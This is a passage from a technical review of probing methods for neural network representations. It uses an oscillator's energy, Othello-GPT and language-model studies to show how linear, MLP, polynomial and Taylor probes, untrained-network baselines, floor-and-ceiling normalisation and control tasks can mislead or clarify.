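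2 (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)(a₁b₃ − a₃b₁)(a₂b₃ − a₃b₂)

A factor vanishes only if two of the directions (aₖ, bₖ) are parallel. Random directions almost never are, so weighted sums of the three units can produce x², xv, v² and any combination of them. For the directions (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1), the energy is

E = (3/2) x² + (x + v)² − (1/2)(2x + v)²

and a linear probe reaches an R² of 1. With three evenly spaced directions of unit length the formula is even simpler, E = (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)/3.

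Nothing in this layer is specific to energy. The units compute squares, and the probe learns a weighted sum of them. It could equally well recover 3x² − 7xv, which has no physical meaning. For a state with n variables, n(n+1)/2 squaring units in general directions are enough to recover any quadratic form in those variables. Ten particles in three dimensions have 60 position and velocity components, so 1,830 units would be enough for any quadratic energy.

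### Untrained ReLU units

Real networks seldom contain squaring units, but the more common ReLU units have a similar effect. Consider a layer of ReLU units without biases (added constants), whose directions are spread evenly around the circle. The unit in direction φ computes σ(x cos φ + v sin φ). In polar coordinates, with x = r cos α and v = r sin α, this is

h_φ = r · max(0, cos(α − φ))

The radius r is √(x² + v²), which equals √(2E), the amplitude of the swing. The cosine is positive over half the circle, where its integral is 2. The average over all directions is therefore

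(1/2π) ∫ h_φ dφ = 2r/2π = r/π

An equal weight on every unit thus gives the amplitude, although the layer has learned nothing.

The energy is half the square of the amplitude, so a linear probe does not get it exactly. Let x and v again be independent standard normal variables. Any weighted sum of these units has the form r·g(α), where g depends only on the angle. The angle is independent of both r and the energy, so any variation in g only adds error, and the best probe uses a constant g. It predicts energy as a straight-line function of r. The averages needed are

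⟨r⟩ = √(π/2),  ⟨r²⟩ = 2,  ⟨r³⟩ = 3√(π/2)

and they give

Cov(r, E) = (⟨r³⟩ − ⟨r⟩⟨r²⟩)/2 = √(π/2)/2

Var(r) = 2 − π/2

Since Var(E) = 1, the share of variance that the probe predicts is

R² = Cov(r, E)² / (Var(r) Var(E)) = (π/8)/(2 − π/2) = π/(16 − 4π) ≈ 0.915

The score approaches this limit quickly as units are added. Four units, one in each direction along the two axes, form |x| + |v| and give the 0.88 found earlier. Eight evenly spaced units reach 0.913. With biases, the units can bend at different distances from the origin, so enough of them can follow the curve r²/2 closely and the score approaches 1.

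An R² of 0.9 from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned about energy, so researchers often compare trained with untrained networks. Tests outside the training range can also help. The best straight line here is about 1.46r − 0.83, which predicts a negative energy for a mass at rest. At an amplitude of 4 it predicts 5.0, while the true energy is 8. A linear probe on a layer that stored the energy itself would still be accurate outside the training range, but so would a linear probe on the three squaring units.

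*Contrast encodes inductive bias* and *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics* use the same construction explicitly as a probe. They pass the small representations of their pendulum models through 512 Softplus units with fixed random weights (Softplus is a smoothed version of ReLU) and train only the weighted sum at the end. Both papers call this a random-feature linear probe, but only the trained part is linear. Given x and v, the probe could compute the energy. Both papers use it for the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, which are part of the state, so there is less risk that the probe computes them itself.

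*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) offers a way to describe what the ReLU layer lacks. It distinguishes a network whose activations are mostly a linear function of the chosen quantities from one with a rich set of features that only allows a linear readout. Its measure reverses the direction of a probe by fitting the activations as a linear function of the quantities, then divides the unexplained variance by the explained variance. A value of 0 means that the activations are entirely a linear function of the quantities.

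For the ReLU layer, with energy as the only quantity, the ratio is 4π − 5, or about 7.6. The activations predict 91% of the variance in energy, but energy accounts for only 12% of the variance in the activations. A high ratio does not prove that the energy is a by-product, because a network might have one unit in a thousand dedicated to storing energy, and its ratio would be even higher.

### Polynomial probes

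Some methods fall between linear and MLP probes, allowing a limited and known amount of nonlinearity. A degree-2 polynomial probe predicts with a weighted sum of the activations, their squares and their pairwise products. On network A, the imagined oscillator model that stores only x and v, this probe has just six coefficients.

Lee and Kondor use a symmetry argument to support linear probes, because two networks with identical outputs have last hidden layers that differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. The proof assumes that the vectors of d activations in the last hidden layer span all d dimensions, and that the matrix turning them into output scores has rank d in both networks.

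A fair family of probes should treat two such networks alike, but probes of the form ax² + bv² + c do not. They recover the energy exactly from a layer that stores x and v, but not from one that stores x and x + v, because the formula for energy then includes the product of the two stored values. Adding a product term makes the family work for both.

MLP probes of a fixed width also pass this test, because their first layer can absorb any linear map and shift. Lee and Kondor's definition of a shallow family excludes them, because it requires the family to be a linear space of finite dimension. The sum of two members must then be a member too, but the sum of two MLPs with 128 hidden units generally needs 256. Random-feature probes meet this requirement but fail the fairness test, since their directions are fixed. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer polynomials to MLPs only if one accepts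 this definition of shallowness.

The rank condition also makes the argument less applicable to physics models. A matrix can have rank d only if it has at least d outputs. Language models meet this condition because they score tens of thousands of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). An oscillator model may output only the next position and velocity, from a last layer of perhaps 64 units. Two such networks can agree on every output without having linearly related hidden layers. For example, one could store x, v and E and the other x, v and xv, with final layers that ignore the third activation.

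Polynomial probes still have practical advantages. A researcher can inspect their coefficients, and their size is easy to control. For n activations and degree ℓ, the number of coefficients is the binomial coefficient C(n + ℓ, ℓ). With 64 activations, a degree-2 probe has 2,145 coefficients, about a quarter as many as an MLP probe with 128 hidden units. With 768 activations, the number rises to 296,065. Lee and Kondor therefore restrict the quadratic part to a few products of two weighted sums each. The oscillator's energy needs two such products, because x² + v² does not factor into real linear terms. In language models of several sizes, a probe with a single product beat linear probes by 17 to 20 percentage points on a task about agreement between tokens. (The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.)

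The lowest degree that gives a perfect score indicates how much polynomial computation the probe does. For the oscillator's energy, a layer that stored the cube roots of x and v would need a probe of degree 6, while network A needs only degree 2, even though both hold the same information. For the pendulum, no polynomial in θ is exact, because the energy contains a cosine.

### The Taylor probe

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, put the nonlinearity on the other side. They wanted to know whether small transformers form certain intermediate quantities, such as the slope w when the task is to continue a series of pairs with y = wx. A network might store w², or some other function of w, instead of w itself. Their Taylor probe looks for coefficients that make

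f(w) = a₁w + a₂w² + … + aₙwⁿ

match a linear function of the activations. It finds them by canonical correlation analysis, a standard method that takes two sets of variables and finds the weighted sum of each that correlates best with the other.

In 25 transformers of different sizes, the larger ones usually stored w linearly, and some stored it as a quadratic. Powers above the second added little. Some of the smallest models did not store w at all, which is possible because y₂ = (y₁/x₁)x₂ can also be calculated as (x₂/x₁)y₁, without the slope. Kantamneni and colleagues then applied the probe to transformers trained on oscillators, looking for the coefficients that determine the next position and velocity from the current ones, rather than for energy.

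When used for energy, the Taylor probe can transform the energy but cannot combine x with v, which is a useful limitation. On network A, with symmetric data, it scores 0, as a linear probe does, because the states (x, v) and (−x, −v) have the same energy and therefore the same powers of it. On a layer that stores only the amplitude √(2E), it scores close to 1 with enough powers, while an ordinary linear probe for energy would reach only 0.915. The Taylor probe therefore suits networks that store a nonlinear function of the energy.

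The Taylor probe does not guard against high scores on untrained units. A weighted sum of the ReLU layer's outputs gives the amplitude, so the Taylor probe does better on this layer than a linear probe does. The squared correlation is about 0.97 with only the energy and its square as targets. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the quantity can be recovered. If a network stores only w², the Taylor probe succeeds even though the sign of w is lost.

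Kantamneni and colleagues also fit the probe in reverse, predicting the activations from w and w². If these explain most of the variance in a layer's activations, they conclude that the layer is probably devoted to w. A reverse fit from the energy to the untrained ReLU layer's activations would explain little of the variance.

### What the gap between MLP and linear scores means

Many studies from 2026 fit both linear and MLP probes and interpret the difference. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines a "probing gap",

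ΔR² = R²(MLP) − R²(linear)

and takes it as a measure of "nonlinear entanglement", meaning that the information is spread across the activations in a tangled form. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which introduces a model that learns to predict the effects of actions from images, similarly uses nonlinear probes to find information that is present but perhaps entangled.

For energy, this reading can be completely wrong. Network A stores position in one activation and velocity in another, which is as simple as a representation of the state can be. Its gap for energy is still 1, the largest possible, because the linear probe is useless and the MLP is perfect. The whole gap comes from the squares in the formula for energy.

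Whether a layer looks entangled can depend on which quantity the researcher probes for. Suppose a layer stores the energy together with cos α and sin α, where α is the oscillator's angle on the plot of v against x. The gap for energy is now 0. But position is a product, √(2E) cos α, and the best linear probe for it has an R² of π/4 (about 0.79), while an MLP probe can approach 1.

A gap between linear and nonlinear probes is easier to interpret when the target is part of the state. In *Identify then Realize* (2026), a model of a pendulum learned its own internal variables from data. Linear probes recovered position with an R² of 0.93 and momentum with 0.85, while nonlinear probes reached 1.000 for both. For a Duffing oscillator, in which the spring's force is not proportional to its stretch, the average R² was 0.69 for linear probes and 1.000 for nonlinear ones. These targets are state variables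 rather than quantities computed from them, so the gap shows that the model stores the state nonlinearly.

A small gap between linear and MLP probes is similarly informative when both score high. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) re-tests LeWorldModel on a task of moving between two rooms and finds an R² for position of 0.9977 with a linear probe and 0.9994 with an MLP. It concludes that the model stores position almost linearly. Zhang, in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, reasons similarly about object positions and game scores in models of two Atari games, where MLP probes did only marginally better. This argument depends mainly on the high linear scores, because a small gap alone could also mean that both probes failed or that the MLP probe was poorly trained.

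In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) take better MLP probe performance as a sign of a more entangled representation. But an MLP probe also does well when a quantity is stored linearly, so its score can't show entanglement without a linear probe's score to compare it with. They describe their model's encoding of the two-room task as entangled but improved because, they say, linear probes did worse and MLP probes did better than on LeWorldModel. Their own figures show both improving, with the linear probe's error falling from 0.0038 to 0.0026. An MLP probe can even do worse than a linear one. For the rotation of a cube, their MLP probe had an error of 1.17 and the linear probe 1.01, with correlations near zero for both, which suggests that the MLP probe had fitted noise.

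The same interpretation appears in work on language models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares how often the correct next token can be decoded from a layer with and without a small MLP. It takes a large gap as evidence of nonlinear encoding, and predicts that steering (pushing the activations in a fixed direction to change the output) will probably fail at that layer. That interpretation is wrong if the MLP computes the answer itself, but the prediction may still hold, because the layer may have no direction that represents the answer.

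Gaps between more elaborate probes are harder to explain. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* tested whether probes could tell physically plausible videos from implausible ones in closely matched pairs. On three V-JEPA models, linear probes judged 43 to 48% of the pairs correctly, MLP probes 72 to 88%, and small transformer probes over 92%. The linear and MLP probes received activations averaged over space and time, while the transformer probes received the whole sequence and could compare an object's positions at different moments. The transformer probes' advantage may therefore come partly from the richer input and partly from computing plausibility themselves.

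*Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* checks its probes by also fitting them to random vectors. This shows whether a probe is fitting noise, but not whether it computes its target, because random vectors contain no state to compute it from.

It is more useful to compare a layer's gap with the gap for the same target on the true state, taken from the simulator. For the oscillator's energy, the gap on the true state is already 1, so a gap of 1 in a network's layer is not evidence of entanglement. The gaps for x and v in that layer would show whether the network also encodes the state nonlinearly. If they are small and the gap for energy is large, the energy formula is probably the cause.

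Comparing layers can also help, because the target stays the same. In the early blocks of the orbit model, Internò and colleagues found that an MLP probe predicted the force better than a linear one, and they describe the physical information there as entangled. But those blocks may only hold positions, from which the MLP probe can calculate the force. The linear probe improved with depth and was best at the tenth block, where its correlation reached 0.91. Under either explanation of the early gap, the network had by then done nonlinear work that made the force predictable from a weighted sum of its activations.

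## Baselines: raw inputs and untrained networks

A linear probe can reach an R² above 0.9 for energy on a layer of random ReLU units, so a high score means little without a baseline. A baseline is the score of the same kind of probe on something that cannot contain the learned computation, usually the network's raw input or an untrained copy of the network.

### What each baseline isolates

A probe on the raw input bypasses the network, so its score shows what the probe can do alone. If the input is the oscillator's x and v and the data are symmetric, a linear probe scores 0 for energy and an MLP probe scores close to 1. If a probe scores no higher on a layer than on the raw input, the comparison gives no evidence that the layer has made energy easier for that kind of probe to predict.

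An untrained copy has the same layers, widths and activation functions as the network under study, but keeps its random starting weights. A probe's score on this copy shows what the architecture supplies before any learning. This baseline can differ greatly from the raw-input baseline. On symmetric data, a linear probe scores 0 on the raw inputs (x, v) and 0.915 on a wide, untrained ReLU layer without biases. A trained layer's score of 0.93 would look impressive compared with the raw inputs alone, but it is only 0.015 higher than the untrained layer's score.

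The choice of activation function and biases can change this baseline completely. If the units use tanh instead of ReLU and have no biases, every unit changes sign when the state goes from (x, v) to (−x, −v), because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The energy stays the same, so no weighted sum of the units correlates with it, and the linear probe scores 0 however wide the layer is. An untrained ReLU network is therefore a poor baseline for a tanh network.

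The baseline probe must also match the probe on the trained layer in size, tuning and number of training examples. Otherwise, the difference between their scores combines the effect of learning with the effect of using different probes. Internò and colleagues' raw-input baseline for the turbulent gas doesn't meet this requirement, because its probe had far more weights to fit than the probe on activations.

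### Random encoders in language research

A linear probe has one weight for every activation, so a wider representation gives it more weights to fit. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, measured the effect of width on sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a single vector. They combined pretrained word vectors using only random weights. Pooling the original vectors of 300 numbers gave 81.5% accuracy at sorting questions by type. Using a random matrix to expand each word vector to 4,096 numbers before pooling raised this to 88.8%. They conclude that the proper baseline for an encoder with 4,096 outputs is a random encoder of the same size.

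Over ten tasks, Wieting and Kiela's best random encoders scored on average only 1.7 points below InferSent, an encoder trained on labelled pairs of sentences, and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which took about a month to train. Wieting and Kiela acknowledge that the comparison with SkipThought is not entirely fair, because SkipThought used older word vectors. They also suspect that one type of random encoder beat the others mainly because it had more settings to tune.

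The amount of data given to the probe matters too. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) used an MLP with 1,000 hidden units to probe LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) for "supertags", detailed grammatical categories that largely determine a sentence's structure. The scores below are for the best layer of an untrained LSTM and of a language model trained on 63 million sentences.

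| Probe training data | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| All (about 50,000 sentences) | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| 1% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

With 1% of the data, the untrained network did no better than a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag (62.3%). Zhang and Bowman suggest that the probe had memorised combinations of neighbouring words and their tags when it had plenty of data.

Training the probe on less data would separate trained from untrained networks less clearly for energy, because the energy formula is so short. On a layer that holds x and v, a degree-2 polynomial probe has six coefficients, and six noise-free states are normally enough to determine them. An MLP probe needs more examples, but it only has to learn two squares.

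### A raw-input score of 0.9

Even a linear probe on the raw input can score highly if the data cover too narrow a range. Suppose that the recordings catch the oscillator mostly on one side of its swing, so that x is normally distributed around μ instead of 0. Let v be normal around 0 and independent of x, and let both have variance 1. With x = μ + a, the energy is

E = μ²/2 + μa + (a² + v²)/2

The first term is constant. The second is linear in x and has variance μ². The third has variance 1, and it is uncorrelated with both a and v because the odd moments vanish. The total variance is therefore μ² + 1, and the best linear probe captures the second term and nothing else:

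R² = μ²/(1 + μ²)

This is 0 at μ = 0, 0.5 at μ = 1 and 0.9 at μ = 3. The best probe at μ = 3 is 3x − 3.5, which gives no weight to velocity. It predicts an energy of −3.5 for a mass at rest at x = 0, where the true energy is 0.

If x and v have standard deviation s instead of 1, the formula becomes

R² = μ²/(μ² + s²)

The score thus depends on the spread of the data relative to their distance from the rest position. When the spread is small by comparison, the data cover a nearly straight piece of the parabola, so the energy looks linear in x. Without the raw-input baseline, a researcher who probed a trained network on such data and got 0.9 might mistakenly conclude that the network had computed the energy.

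### Conditional probing

The obvious way to use a baseline is to subtract it. Hewitt and colleagues call this baselined probing and write it as

Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B)

where φ(X) is the layer's representation of the input X, B is the baseline and Perf is a probe's score. The difference can be misleading when the layer and the baseline contain different parts of the answer. Take the oscillator at μ = 3 and a layer that stores a single number, q = (x − 3)² + v². This is twice the part of the energy that the linear probe on raw inputs misses. A linear probe on q has an R² of only 0.1, because q accounts for a variance of 1 out of 10. The difference from the baseline is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, although the network has done all the squaring.

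Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

The brackets join two vectors into one, and 0 is a vector of zeros that keeps the two probes the same size. The layer now has to supply only what the baseline lacks. In the example, a linear probe given x, v and q reproduces the energy exactly, so the gain is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

Hewitt and colleagues tried both methods on ELMo, a language model with two context-sensitive layers above a layer of fixed word vectors. With plain subtraction, the usable information about a word's part of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first context-sensitive layer to 0.16 in the second. With conditional probing, it fell from 0.22 to 0.20. About half of the apparent decline was therefore a loss of information that the word vectors already supplied.

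### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A gain of 0.1 is small if the baseline left 0.8 to find, but it is everything if the baseline left only 0.1. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore measures a score against two reference points. Let T be the target, I the network's full input and O some restricted part or summary of that input. The floor is the best R² that any predictor could reach from O, and the ceiling is the best R² from I:

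floor = 1 − ⟨Var(T | O)⟩ / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − ⟨Var(T | I)⟩ / Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the variance of the target that remains once O is known. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score a probe must exceed before its success is evidence of anything beyond O. A probe can score below the floor, which makes U negative.

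The paper's results for scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, show how much the baseline can matter. The probe's target depends partly on how thoroughly each cell was measured and partly on real biological variation. In one dataset the probe's R² was 0.81, but thoroughness of measurement alone gave 0.60. In another the probe's R² was only 0.57, but the baseline was 0.13. The probe recovered similar shares of the headroom above the baseline in both datasets, 57% and 52%.

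*How High Is 0.6?* computes baselines for language-model probes from the text alone. Earlier work had used probes to predict the coordinates of places from the activations of the language model Llama-2 on their names. For places around the world, the probes reached an R² of 0.88 to 0.91, while predictions from the spelling of the names reached 0.61. For places in New York City, spelling reached 0.33, and the probes reached 0.22 on the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.36 on the largest. The New York scores are therefore weak evidence that the models have an internal map of the city.

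Conditional probing can use the same scale if its gain is divided by the headroom. With a floor for linear probes only, the ordinary U for the layer that stores q is (0.1 − 0.9)/0.1 = −8, while the conditional version is 0.1/0.1 = 1. The paper also shows why the ceiling is needed. In its experiments, small transformers were trained to combine the results of simulated studies and then tested on much noisier data. The noisier data contained less information about one quantity, so the headroom for that quantity fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The conditional gain also fell, from 0.58 to 0.31, which on its own would suggest a worse representation, but the normalised score stayed at 0.95.

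Headroom can disappear because the ceiling falls or because the floor rises, and oscillators of unknown mass illustrate both. If O is the state (x, v), the earlier half-and-half mixture of masses 1 and 2 has a floor of 0.82. If the input also reveals the mass, for instance through a collision with a known object, the ceiling is 1 and the headroom is 0.18. If the input shows only free motion, which is the same for both masses, the ceiling falls to 0.82 and no headroom is left. If the masses hardly differ, the energy barely depends on which mass is present, so the floor rises towards 1.

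### Restricting the baseline for energy

When the input contains the full state of an oscillator of known mass, the ceiling for decoding energy is 1, because the state determines the energy. If the baseline may use the state and a nonlinear decoder, the floor is also 1. This leaves no headroom, and a perfect score makes U equal to 0/0. The ceiling is the same for trained and untrained networks, since neither can contain more information than its input. No score on such a test can show that the network learned anything about energy.

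The gap reappears if the researcher restricts the baseline's inputs or the calculations it can perform. The floors below are for independent, standard normal x and v.

| Baseline | Floor | What a higher score on a layer would show |
|---|---|---|
| x and v, nonlinear probe | 1 | No higher score is possible |
| x only, nonlinear probe | 0.5 | The layer has information about speed |
| x and v, linear probe | 0 | The layer has done some nonlinear work |
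| Untrained wide ReLU layer without biases, linear probe | 0.915 | The layer makes energy easier to read than random units do |

Removing the velocity from the baseline creates headroom of 0.5, but the test then detects speed rather than energy. An MLP probe on Network A, which stores only x and v, recovers all of this headroom even though the network has not computed any energy. The test is still useful for a network that takes video as input, because that network has to work out the velocity itself.

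Restricting the decoder comes closer to the original question. Against a linear floor of 0, a linear probe gives U = 0 on network A and U = 1 on network B, which stores the finished energy. A linear floor departs from the strict definition of the floor as the best possible prediction from O. *How High Is 0.6?* makes a similar departure for language models. There, O is a description of the whole text and in principle contains everything the model read, so the floor measures what a decoder can learn from O with the probe's own training data. The ceiling should not be restricted to linear decoders, because a linear probe on (x, v) would give a "ceiling" of 0, which network B would exceed.

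The untrained layer is the strictest of the baselines that still leave room for a higher score. Its headroom is only 0.085, so a small error in estimating the floor changes U a lot. If the true floor is 0.915 but a poorly fitted baseline gives 0.85, a layer no better than random units will appear to recover 43% of the headroom.

### The Othello board

Probes of a network that plays the board game Othello are the best-documented case of baselines changing a conclusion. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from the list of earlier moves, without giving it the board state. After training on 20 million games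 of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes the nonlinear probes as two-layer MLPs, one for each of the 64 tiles. The error rates below are the lowest at any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
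|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on human championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" would give an error of about 47%, so even the untrained network kept some information about the moves. A nonlinear probe did hardly better than a linear one on the untrained network, but far better on the trained networks. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT had formed a fundamentally nonlinear representation of the board.

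The untrained baseline works as a test here because the board is hard to compute from the moves. A probe would have to replay up to 60 turns of flipping, which is far beyond a two-layer MLP trained on a blend of all the moves. Energy is much easier to compute, so an MLP probe on an untrained network that receives x and v would typically score close to 1, and the difference between trained and untrained networks would disappear.

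The part of the conclusion about nonlinearity did not hold up. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) relabelled the tiles as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75.0% with absolute colours. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found nearly the same, with accuracy rising from 90.8% to 99.5% through the layers.

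The two sets of labels differ by one multiplication. Let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let m be +1 for a tile that belongs to the player to move, −1 for one that belongs to the opponent and 0 for an empty tile. The absolute colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = p·m

A linear probe cannot multiply p by m, but an MLP probe can. The network computed the flips, and the nonlinear probe converted the result into black and white labels. The nonlinearity came from the choice of target, as with the squares in the formula for energy.

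Nanda and colleagues report 34 to 37% accuracy for linear probes on an untrained network, whereas Li and colleagues found 71 to 73%. The lower figure is worse than always guessing "empty", which a well-fitted probe should at least match, so the probes behind it were probably not trained as well as the others. This low baseline exaggerates the benefit of training the network, although the trained network's 99.6% would be impressive beside either figure.

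*How High Is 0.6?* adds a stricter baseline based on the moves. A decoder gets progressively more information about each tile but never simulates a flip. With only the move number and the tile's position, its accuracy is 0.62. Adding facts about the most recent moves raises it to 0.66. Adding who first placed a disc on the tile, and how long ago, raises it to 0.80, or 0.81 for the relative labels. This last addition describes the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. The maximum accuracy possible from the moves is exactly 1, because they determine the board.

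| Target | Probe | Accuracy | Floor | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty | Linear | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Black/white/empty | Nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mine/theirs/empty | Linear | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear probe for absolute colours does worse than a record of who placed each disc. The probe's score is about what it would get by detecting only which tiles were empty. If 46% of tiles are empty, as the paper's chance score suggests, a probe that identified all of them and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score 0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73. Conditional probing leads to the same conclusion. Adding the network's activations to the placement record changes the linear probe's accuracy by −0.001 for absolute colours and by +0.18 for relative ones.

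The nonlinear probe's U of 0.45 probably understates how much information the network holds. The paper fitted its probes on about 4,700 positions per tile, fewer than in the original work, where the same kind of probe reached 98.3% accuracy. If the two test sets were comparable, that would be a U of about 0.9. The floor of 0.80 could also be higher, because the placement record ignores flips and a decoder that guessed at them with simple rules would do better.

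The placement record, a summary of the raw input, also beats every probe on the untrained network, the best of which was right about 75% of the time. The untrained network alone would therefore have been too weak a baseline here.

### When the untrained network keeps more

A trained network can also score below its untrained copy, even if it has learned something. Random weights tend to spread the input over many activations without favouring any part of it. Training may discard whatever the task does not need, so the untrained copy may preserve the state better. Zhang and Bowman saw this when they trained probes to name the words near a given position. Every trained LSTM did worse than the untrained ones, although the best of the trained LSTMs did much better on grammar.

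In one of their comparisons, whether the trained network outscores the untrained one depends on how much data the probe is trained on. An LSTM trained on a million sentences to reproduce its input scored 84.0% on supertags with all the probe data, below the untrained network's 85.4%. With 1% of the data, it scored 69.4%, above the untrained network's 62.0%. Training had given the LSTM some useful structure, but this didn't show in the scores when the probe had all the data.

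The same can happen with energy. Suppose a trained layer has discarded everything except the amplitude of the swing, √(2E), so that all its activations are multiples of this number. A linear probe for energy has an R² of 0.915 on this layer, but approaches 1 on a wide untrained ReLU layer with suitably spread biases. The trained layer scores about 0.08 lower even though it has isolated almost exactly the quantity in question. The comparison reverses if the untrained layer has the same number of independent activations as the trained one, since a linear probe on a single random ReLU unit without a bias has an R² of only 0.12.

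Conditional probing does not help in this example because the untrained layer already predicts the energy almost perfectly, so the trained layer has almost nothing to add. It helps when the baseline predicts less well. For instance, adding the amplitude to a baseline of raw x and v raises a linear probe's score from 0 to 0.915.

An MLP probe may predict energy better from a trained network than from its untrained copy even if the trained network doesn't compute energy. Training on video may only make the network represent position x and velocity v more clearly, leaving the probe to calculate the energy from them. Probing both networks for x and v helps detect this. If the trained network's advantage is just as large for x and v as for energy, the better energy score may reflect only a better representation of the state.

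## Control tasks: what random labels do and do not rule out

In a control task, the researcher trains the same kind of probe on the trained network's activations but replaces the real target with a made-up one. The score shows how well the probe can learn something that there is no reason to expect the network to store. An untrained-network baseline instead uses the real target with activations from an untrained network.

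### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang built their best-known control task for parts of speech, the grammatical classes of words. In the real task, a probe gives each word in a text one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The control task takes four steps:

1. List every distinct word in the vocabulary.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, with the same tag frequencies as in real text.
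3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on these tags and score it on held-out sentences.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

No rule connects words to their random tags, so the probe has to learn each word's tag separately. It can still do well on held-out sentences, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. The results below are for ELMo's first context-sensitive layer.

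| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on real tags, but by 21.6 points on random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its small advantage on real tags may come from the probe's flexibility. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to constrain a probe at the time, but it did not make this one more selective. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units increased selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on real tags. Training on fewer sentences or penalising large weights also increased selectivity at some settings.

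On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, the MLP probe got 92.3% with real labels and 93.0% with made-up ones. In the made-up version, each vocabulary word always pointed to the same target, which was itself, the first word of the sentence or the last.

Hewitt and Liang's MLP probe often labelled singular names that end in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural names. They suspect that it found separate signs that a word was a name and that it was plural, and combined them. If so, the probe worked out a category from stored parts, which is closer to the problem with energy than memorising words is.

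### Control scores depend on the representation too

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as tasks that only the probe itself can learn. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this by resetting all of GPT-2's weights to random values. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, the reset would not have changed it.

| Method | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Control accuracy, reset GPT-2 |
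|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | 48.8% | 35.8% |
| MLP | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 74.5% | 7.7% |

Their own method, prompting, trains a series of vectors that go in front of the text so that the network itself outputs the answer. It had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for logistic regression. Yet on the reset network it scored only 13.1% on real tags, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, so it seems to have learned the least by itself. They conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

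Hewitt and Liang's paper contains most of a reply. On the control task, the probe has to learn which random tag goes with each word, but it can do this only if the representation distinguishes the words. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their materials as well as their skill, and they use this dependence to compare ELMo's layers. The linear probe's control accuracy was 71.2% on the first context-sensitive layer and 65.2% on the second, while its accuracy on real tags differed by only 0.6 points between the layers. They suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on the identity of the word.

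They also probed an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. Control accuracy was 75.7%, higher than on either trained layer, whereas resetting GPT-2 lowered control accuracy. The results probably differ because resetting GPT-2 also randomised its word vectors.

The reply justifies subtracting the control score when judging one probe on one representation, but it does not support the claim that only the probe matters. If two networks differ in selectivity, the reason may be that one makes words easier to identify.

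### A control that overturned six results

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) used a control task to check MLP probes on six language models. The probes had 1,024 hidden units and were trained to predict, from the models' activations, the answers to simple tasks such as naming an object's usual colour. Nadaf counted a prediction as correct if the right answer was among the probe's ten highest-ranked answers, and tested the probes only on objects left out of their training data.

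The colour probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88, which would normally count as a success. But control probes, trained with randomly reassigned colours, scored between 0.88 and 0.99 and beat the real probe on every model. Nadaf required a selectivity of at least 0.05, so all six apparent successes counted as failures. With only about eight colours, a probe allowed ten guesses can name nearly all of them without considering the object.

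On another task, finding a word's first letter, the probe on one Gemma model scored 0.91 and its control scored 0.35. The control's score is roughly what ten random guesses among 26 letters would give, so the real probe was clearly using information in the activations.

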